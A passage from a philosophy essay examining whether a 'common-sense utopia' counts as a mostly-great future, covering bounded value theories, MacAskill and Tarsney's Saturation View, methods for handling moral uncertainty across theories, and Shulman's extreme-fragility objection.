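Very bad futures cause further difficulties. Suppose value has a lower limit of −1 and the world already contains ten units of net bad, for a value of −0.999. A coin toss will either cancel all of the bad or add more, however vast the amount. The toss has an expected value of about −0.5, which is better than −0.999, so the joint view favours it. Similarly, on separate views with a lower limit, creating a small amount of happiness can justify adding any amount of suffering to a world already full of bads.

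If value has no lower limit, the view tends to favour extinction. If each unit of net bad subtracts 0.5, a dystopia that filled the reachable universe would be worth −5 × 10²¹, and a chance of about 2 in 10²² of reaching it would cancel out the value of a near-certain best feasible future. But Moorhouse and MacAskill note that human extinction might not be an improvement if aliens would then settle our part of the cosmos and would probably do worse. An objector who wanted a modest, happy world to be good enough is unlikely to welcome either result.

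A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* suggested a way around scale-tipping. On this proposal, a world's value is its average wellbeing multiplied by a function of population size that levels off, but if the average is negative, wellbeing is simply added up. One more happy galaxy among millions barely changes either factor, so it can't tip the result. MacAskill agreed that this works, and identified the proposal as the simplest variable-value view, which he credits to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. (Tarsney and Thomas credit Hurka, in 1983.) But he found three other faults. The view has to be difference-making or it will be linear in practice, it makes the value of new lives depend on unaffected people, and it probably makes near-term extinction look very good. Tarsney and Thomas support the first point with a proof that variable-value views converge with critical-level views when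 the background population is large enough.

The proposal may not even make the target wide. Under it, the value of a large population depends almost entirely on average wellbeing, which has no ceiling of its own. If the best possible minds could be more than twice as well off as very happy humans, a world of very happy humans would not be mostly-great, however many there were.

### The Saturation View

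MacAskill and the philosopher Christian Tarsney have since developed a bounded theory built around variety. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (draft, 24 April 2026) begins with what MacAskill calls the monoculture problem. On the total view, and on almost every existing alternative, the best use of fixed resources is to find the most efficient kind of life and copy it over and over. MacAskill compares Variety, a world of very many excellent and very different lives, with Homogeneity, an equally large world in which everyone is an identical copy of the best-off person in Variety. He thinks Homogeneity is worse, although it contains more wellbeing.

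The theory arranges all possible types of experience in a space, with similar types close together. Each good experience adds value at its own point and in a small area around it, and better experiences add more. Each further experience in the same area adds less, and the value there can never exceed a fixed limit. The value of a world is the total from good experiences minus the total from bad ones. MacAskill's toy version has nine types on a square grid, and each experience also adds value in neighbouring cells. Copies of a single type can add value in at most six cells, so a world with only one type is always worth less than 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

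This theory avoids some of the earlier problems. It evaluates the whole world, so it doesn't violate stochastic dominance. It calculates the brightness of goods and bads separately, but on the version that treats them symmetrically, a few bads can darken only a small area, so a tiny flaw can't ruin a very good future.

It is still fussy, because coverage is so demanding. In *The Saturation View*, a follow-up post that answers comments on the draft, MacAskill says that if the theory is even approximately right, eutopia "really is a very narrow target". A future could contain only lives of utter joy, and a great variety of them, and still achieve a small fraction of the possible value because all of those lives were human-like. It would lack the types of experience open only to AI systems or alien-like beings. Variety also might not arise by default, because people who each pursue the best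 life for themselves may all choose much the same one.

MacAskill connects this to an older exchange. In *Value is Fragile*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a mind with almost all human values except boredom, which would replay a single optimised experience forever. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, replied, on MacAskill's brief account, that it does not seem so hard to specify something that avoids this. The Saturation View sets a higher standard than Yudkowsky's example, since a civilisation with a normal human dislike of repetition could still leave most possible kinds of experience unrealised. But Grace's point may still have some force, because "explore widely" is a fairly simple instruction, and a society could follow it without getting every detail of human value right. The difficulty would be getting people to care about kinds of experience that none of them could have.

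### Objections to valuing variety

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people's lives worse and nobody's better. Ranking Variety above Homogeneity therefore violates the Pareto principle, on which a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. The Forethought draft argues that if everyone in Variety were raised to the level of its best-off person, the result would be better by Pareto. That result would have the same levels of wellbeing as Homogeneity, so if only those levels matter, the two are equally good, and Homogeneity is better than Variety.

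MacAskill replies that strict Pareto also rules out any intrinsic value in nature, art or knowledge, and that many people accept such values. He also appeals to choices within a life. Most of us would rather have many wonderful experiences than one perfect moment repeated forever, even though some moments would then be less good than they could have been. If the boundaries between people are not morally fundamental, the same should apply across lives. This second reply is hard to accept, because nobody has the whole varied set of lives and can be glad of it, as a person can with the experiences in a single life.

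Another objection is that the Saturation View violates separability, the principle that which option is better should not depend on people the choice doesn't affect. On this view, the value of creating a happy person can depend on how many similar people lived in ancient Egypt or live in distant galaxies. MacAskill answers that anyone who values variety must accept some dependence of this kind. In his theory, it arises only between similar experiences, and only once there are very many of them, so the values of two populations with entirely different experiences add together.

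That answer is weaker if the universe is infinite. MacAskill allows that other civilisations may already have reached the ceiling for every kind of value. Human choices would then add nothing, unless we count infinitesimal improvements, as he is inclined to do. The theory also implies that extra suffering hardly matters where there is already enough of the same kind. He considers the theory's treatment of very bad worlds the strongest argument against it, but he argues that any theory with a lower limit on value has similar implications if we maximise expected value.

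The size of the landscape affects the width of the target more than any of these objections do. Suppose human-like experiences make up a share h of the landscape's total possible value, and the best feasible future would achieve a share m. A future that achieved everything human-like and nothing else would be worth h/m as much as the best feasible one. If m is 50%, an h of 1% gives 0.02, while an h of 30% gives 0.6, enough for the future to be mostly-great.

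MacAskill treats the distances and sizes in the landscape mainly as ways to produce plausible moral verdicts, and he does not measure these shares. He gives barely good experiences a small share partly because the theory would otherwise rank worlds with enormous numbers of them above excellent worlds. An easygoing liberal could use the same method to give human-like experiences a large share. His intuition that a world is poorer if some wonderful kind of moment never occurs gives her a reason to value variety, but not to think that most of the valuable variety is inhuman.

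Even if human-like experience accounted for a large share of possible value, common-sense utopia might still not count as a great future. MacAskill suggests it could take trillions of trillions of trillions of near-copies to bring an area of the landscape halfway to its limit. A population of a hundred billion at a time would then be far too small to get near the limit even in the human part of the landscape, and value would again grow almost in proportion to population size.

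## Which moral view should count when we are unsure?

A person can accept the case against easygoing views and still think there is a substantial probability that one of them is true. If so, perhaps she should treat a common-sense utopia as mostly-great when deciding what to aim for. This fallback version of the objection requires only that an easygoing view be likely enough to affect her decision.

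The objector gains only from credence in views on which a common-sense utopia already comes close to the ceiling on value. MacAskill clearly takes a ceiling seriously, since Forethought published his Saturation View in April 2026. But that view is fussy, as most bounded views are.

### Averaging three views

Moorhouse and MacAskill work through an example with three utilitarian views, each with a credence of one third. The first has no limit on value in either direction, the second has a limit in both, and the third has only an upper limit. The last column gives the average.

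| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.533 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | −3,334 |

On this method, common-sense utopia scores (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.533, just above the 0.5 needed to count as mostly-great. The objector still needs to be quite confident in the two bounded views. If her combined credence in them is c, common-sense utopia is worth about 0.8c, which reaches 0.5 only when c is at least 62.5%. At a credence of 20%, it would be worth 0.16.

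Moorhouse and MacAskill then compare two options. The safe one has a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If we treat eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst, the averages give

- safe: 0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.533 + 0.05 × 0 ≈ 0.53
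- ambitious: 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × (−3,334) ≈ −333

The safe option wins by a huge margin because of the −10,000 in the last view, not because common-sense utopia scores well. If the 10% chance of dystopia were a chance of extinction instead, the ambitious option would be worth 0.7 and would win. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of dystopia would be enough to make the safe option better.

### Why 0 and 1 are not neutral

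Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this way of averaging. Each view's unit of value is arbitrary, so the views alone don't determine how the gap between two futures on one view compares in size with the same gap on another. Multiplying all the numbers on the unbounded view by a million wouldn't change how it ranks any gamble, but it would make that view dominate most averages. Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparison.

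Setting extinction to 0 and the best feasible future to 1 on every view therefore assumes that the difference in value between them is equally large on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that this makes a view's weight depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Suppose some project was worth a thousandth of the best feasible future on the unbounded view before the discovery. Afterwards it would be worth less than a trillionth, while its value on a low-bounded view would hardly change. The unbounded view would lose almost all its influence over how we evaluate the project because the universe turned out to have room for more value, which seems backwards.

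Using the worst feasible future as one of the fixed points has the same fault. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give a separate reason for not giving every moral view the same range from worst to best in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. In their example, Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian view with limits at ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She has 1% credence in a view on which lying is absolutely wrong and almost every act is either permissible or forbidden. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. If both views have the same range, lying is as bad on the second view as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the first, so her 1% credence is enough to require her to tell the truth.

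### Giving each view an equal say

Variance normalisation gives every moral view's scores the same spread, measured across all the scores rather than just the highest and lowest. Suppose two teachers mark the same essays, one giving marks between 50 and 60 and the other between 0 and 100. To combine their judgments fairly, we might use the number of standard deviations each mark is above or below that teacher's average. (The standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average, and the variance is its square.) For moral views, we assign a probability to each outcome, find the standard deviation of each view's scores, divide the scores by it, and average the results, weighting each view by our credence in it.

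*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends this method with a principle of equal say, which holds that views with equal credence should have equal influence. A view that rates all options the same has no influence on any choice, so Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors measure a view's influence by how far its scores are from being all equal. If we use straight-line distance, giving views equal influence means giving their scores equal variance. Other measures of distance favour other methods, including the range method that fails in Sophie's case. A second argument, based on how much a little more credence in a view would improve decisions by that view's own standard, also supports equalizing variance.

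Moorhouse and MacAskill report that their two options look about equally attractive under variance normalisation, with the safe one slightly ahead. The figures below show how this can happen, using invented probabilities of 10% for the best feasible future, 0.5% for the worst, and 44.75% each for common-sense utopia and extinction.

| View | Standard deviation | Best feasible future, rescaled | Safe option, rescaled | Ambitious option, rescaled |
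|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 0.31 | 3.23 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Bounded above and below | 0.43 | 2.32 | 1.78 | 1.39 |
| Bounded above only | 705 | 0.001 | 0.001 | −1.42 |
| Average | | 1.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Rescaling shrinks the enormous disvalue of dystopia on the last view, so that disvalue no longer determines the result by itself. But the result is sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. If the probability of the worst future is 1% rather than 0.5%, with the extra 0.5 percentage points taken equally from common-sense utopia and extinction, the ambitious option scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.63.

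On the same figures, common-sense utopia averages 0.62, a third of the 1.85 for the best feasible future, so it is no longer mostly-great. The safe option, which usually leads to common-sense utopia, is still the better choice, so a narrow target is compatible with a preference for safety.

### Comparing views two at a time

The pairwise method instead compares two views at a point where they seem to agree. Moorhouse and MacAskill begin with the unbounded view and the one bounded above only. On both, each extra unit of suffering is as bad as the last, and the two views agree on every choice that involves only bads, so it is natural to conclude that the worst feasible future is equally bad on both. That future scores −1 on the unbounded view and −10,000 on the other, so we multiply every score on the unbounded view by 10,000.

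Next they compare the two bounded views, which give the same verdicts whenever all the outcomes are better than extinction. The gap between extinction and the upper limit should therefore be the same on both, so their scores need no adjustment. The two steps put all three views on one scale, where the best feasible future is worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1 on each bounded view.

The ambitious option now averages about 1,667 and the safe one about 167. Common-sense utopia is worth less than a thousandth of the best feasible future. An objector would have to be more than 99.99% confident in the bounded views to count it as mostly-great.

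One attraction of this scale is that the views nearly agree about common-sense utopia, which is worth 1 on the unbounded view and 0.8 on the others, and differ mainly over how much better things could get. But the method no longer gives the views equal say, since even a small credence in the unbounded view can dominate most decisions about good futures. The result also depends on where we assume the views agree. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* points out that if total and average utilitarianism agree about worlds with one person, total utilitarianism dominates nearly every real decision about population. If they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism dominates instead.

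Defenders of the pairwise method can reply that fairness is irrelevant because theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. They can add that if more really is at stake on one view, our decisions should reflect that. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors record this reply and say they disagree among themselves about whether equal say bears on how theories actually compare.

### Are the fair methods fussy?

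Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on the unbounded view than on either bounded view, under both the best statistical method of comparison and the best non-statistical one. The unbounded view should therefore have the most influence when all the options are better than extinction, and in this sense the fairest ways of handling uncertainty are fussy. They call these comparisons "very thorny" and do not draw a strong conclusion. They also stress that plausible methods give different answers about which option is best, because some depend on both the best and worst futures and others almost entirely on the worst.

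A footnote in Forethought's text of the essay gives a reason to doubt even this. Suppose two negotiators, one for an unbounded view and one for a bounded view, must divide control of the universe before they know its size, which is equally likely to be small or large. On the unbounded view, control of the small universe is worth 1 and control of the large one 1,000. On the bounded view, control of either is worth 1. If they toss a coin for control in each case, the first negotiator expects about 250 and the second 0.5. If instead the second negotiator gets the small universe outright and a 10% chance of controlling the large one, the first expects 450 and the second 0.55, so both gain.

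If physics might have allowed far more value than our universe does, perhaps infinitely more, we live in one of the small universes. Under such a bargain, unbounded views would have very little influence here, and easygoing views could have much more. One can object that nobody made this bargain, and that someone who wants to know which futures are better has no clear reason to honour it. This objection also weakens the case for equal say, since a fair division of influence between theories is just as fictional.

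Variance normalisation also has a version of this problem even without bargaining. Its defenders want to use a person's prior probabilities, from before she learns anything about the world, so that the scale does not shift as she learns. Those probabilities should presumably give some chance to much larger universes. Suppose we add to the example a one-in-a-million chance of a universe where a million times as much value is achievable on the unbounded view. The standard deviation on that view rises from 0.31 to about 1,000, so the view gets almost no weight in evaluating our own future. Common-sense utopia is then worth about 80% as much as the best feasible future, up from a third.

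Moorhouse and MacAskill could exclude such universes and consider only our own. But then discovering that our universe was larger than expected would again reduce the weight of the unbounded view, the result they called absurd when rejecting the first method. The pairwise method avoids this dilemma, so their conclusion rests mainly on that method, and an objector who insists on equal say still has some grounds to resist it.

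### Shulman's objection from extreme fragility

In August 2025 the researcher Carl Shulman raised a different problem in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*. Suppose value is extremely fragile because it is the product of many factors, most of which will go wrong. There is then much to gain in principle, but many factors would still be wrong after any improvement we could make. A tenfold gain might take the future only from 10⁻¹⁰ of the optimum to 10⁻⁹. Shulman contrasts this with worlds where better knowledge, bargaining and wealth lead people to get things right systematically, so that success means reaching the optimum. Protecting those worlds from disruption, for example by preventing a "whimsical permanent dictatorship", therefore achieves more.

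If the two kinds of world are equally likely, reducing the risk of disruption in the robust one by one in a million is worth about a thousand times as much as the tenfold gain in the fragile one.

MacAskill replied that the objection works if there are a hundred factors, but perhaps not if there are five. If every factor is at one half, perfecting one of them doubles the value of the future. That gain is about 0.03 of the maximum value with five factors, and less than 10⁻³⁰ of it with a hundred. He suggested that the best opportunities may lie where value depends on only a few factors and society has already got all but one right, or in actions that improve all the factors together. Moorhouse added that the second approach might look much like preventing the disruptions Shulman has in mind.

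MacAskill also separated two reasons why a great future might be easy to reach. Future people might converge on the best values and promote them, or the target might be wide because value has a low ceiling. He accepts Shulman's argument in the first case, and *Convergence and Compromise* makes a similar one, using the example of someone with a billionth of all power. If no beings would converge, then even if she increased her power a hundredfold, the future would have less than a millionth of the value it would have if she held all the power. If broad convergence is possible, she could probably do more good by helping humanity to survive or flourish.

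In the second case, MacAskill thinks the argument fails because the best future on a bounded view and the best future on an unbounded view need not be equally valuable. Treating both as 100% repeats the mistake of the first averaging method.

The distinction is sound. Whether people converge is a fact about the world, so we can use a single moral view to compare worlds where they do and don't. A ceiling is part of the moral view itself, so comparing bounded and unbounded views requires an exchange rate. But this doesn't show that Shulman's conclusion is wrong. Suppose the optimum is worth 1 on the bounded view and k on the unbounded view. Securing the bounded optimum then gains 1, while raising the future from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the unbounded optimum gains k × 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. If k is 10,000, as in the pairwise example, the second gain is only 0.000009, and Shulman's conclusion holds. It fails once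 k is above about a billion, which is quite possible if the ceiling is near one star system's worth of value and the reachable universe has 10²² stars.

The two cases are also less separate than the reply suggests. *Convergence and Compromise* reports that MacAskill expects to have weaker preferences about the cosmos as a whole if there is no convergence, so less would be at stake for him. He calls this reason "much more debatable", but it means that whether there is convergence can affect how much a future matters as well as how likely it is to go well. The robust worlds Shulman describes depend on knowledge, bargaining and wealth, so the exception for low ceilings barely affects his argument. The exception matters more to an objector who wants to use his argument to support an easygoing view.

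### Satisfying both kinds of view

Some decisions may not require choosing between the views. Philosophical Multicore's *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026) considers someone torn between the view that humanity should survive in any reasonable numbers and the view that we should fill the universe with beings who have as much wellbeing as possible. A small region would be enough for the first view, leaving the rest for the second, as in a trade between people with different values. *Convergence and Compromise* similarly recommends giving a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy.

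This works for dividing up galaxies but not for choosing between the safe and ambitious options, because extinction would destroy both shares. It also doesn't make the target wide, since the rest of the universe would still have to be used in the right way.
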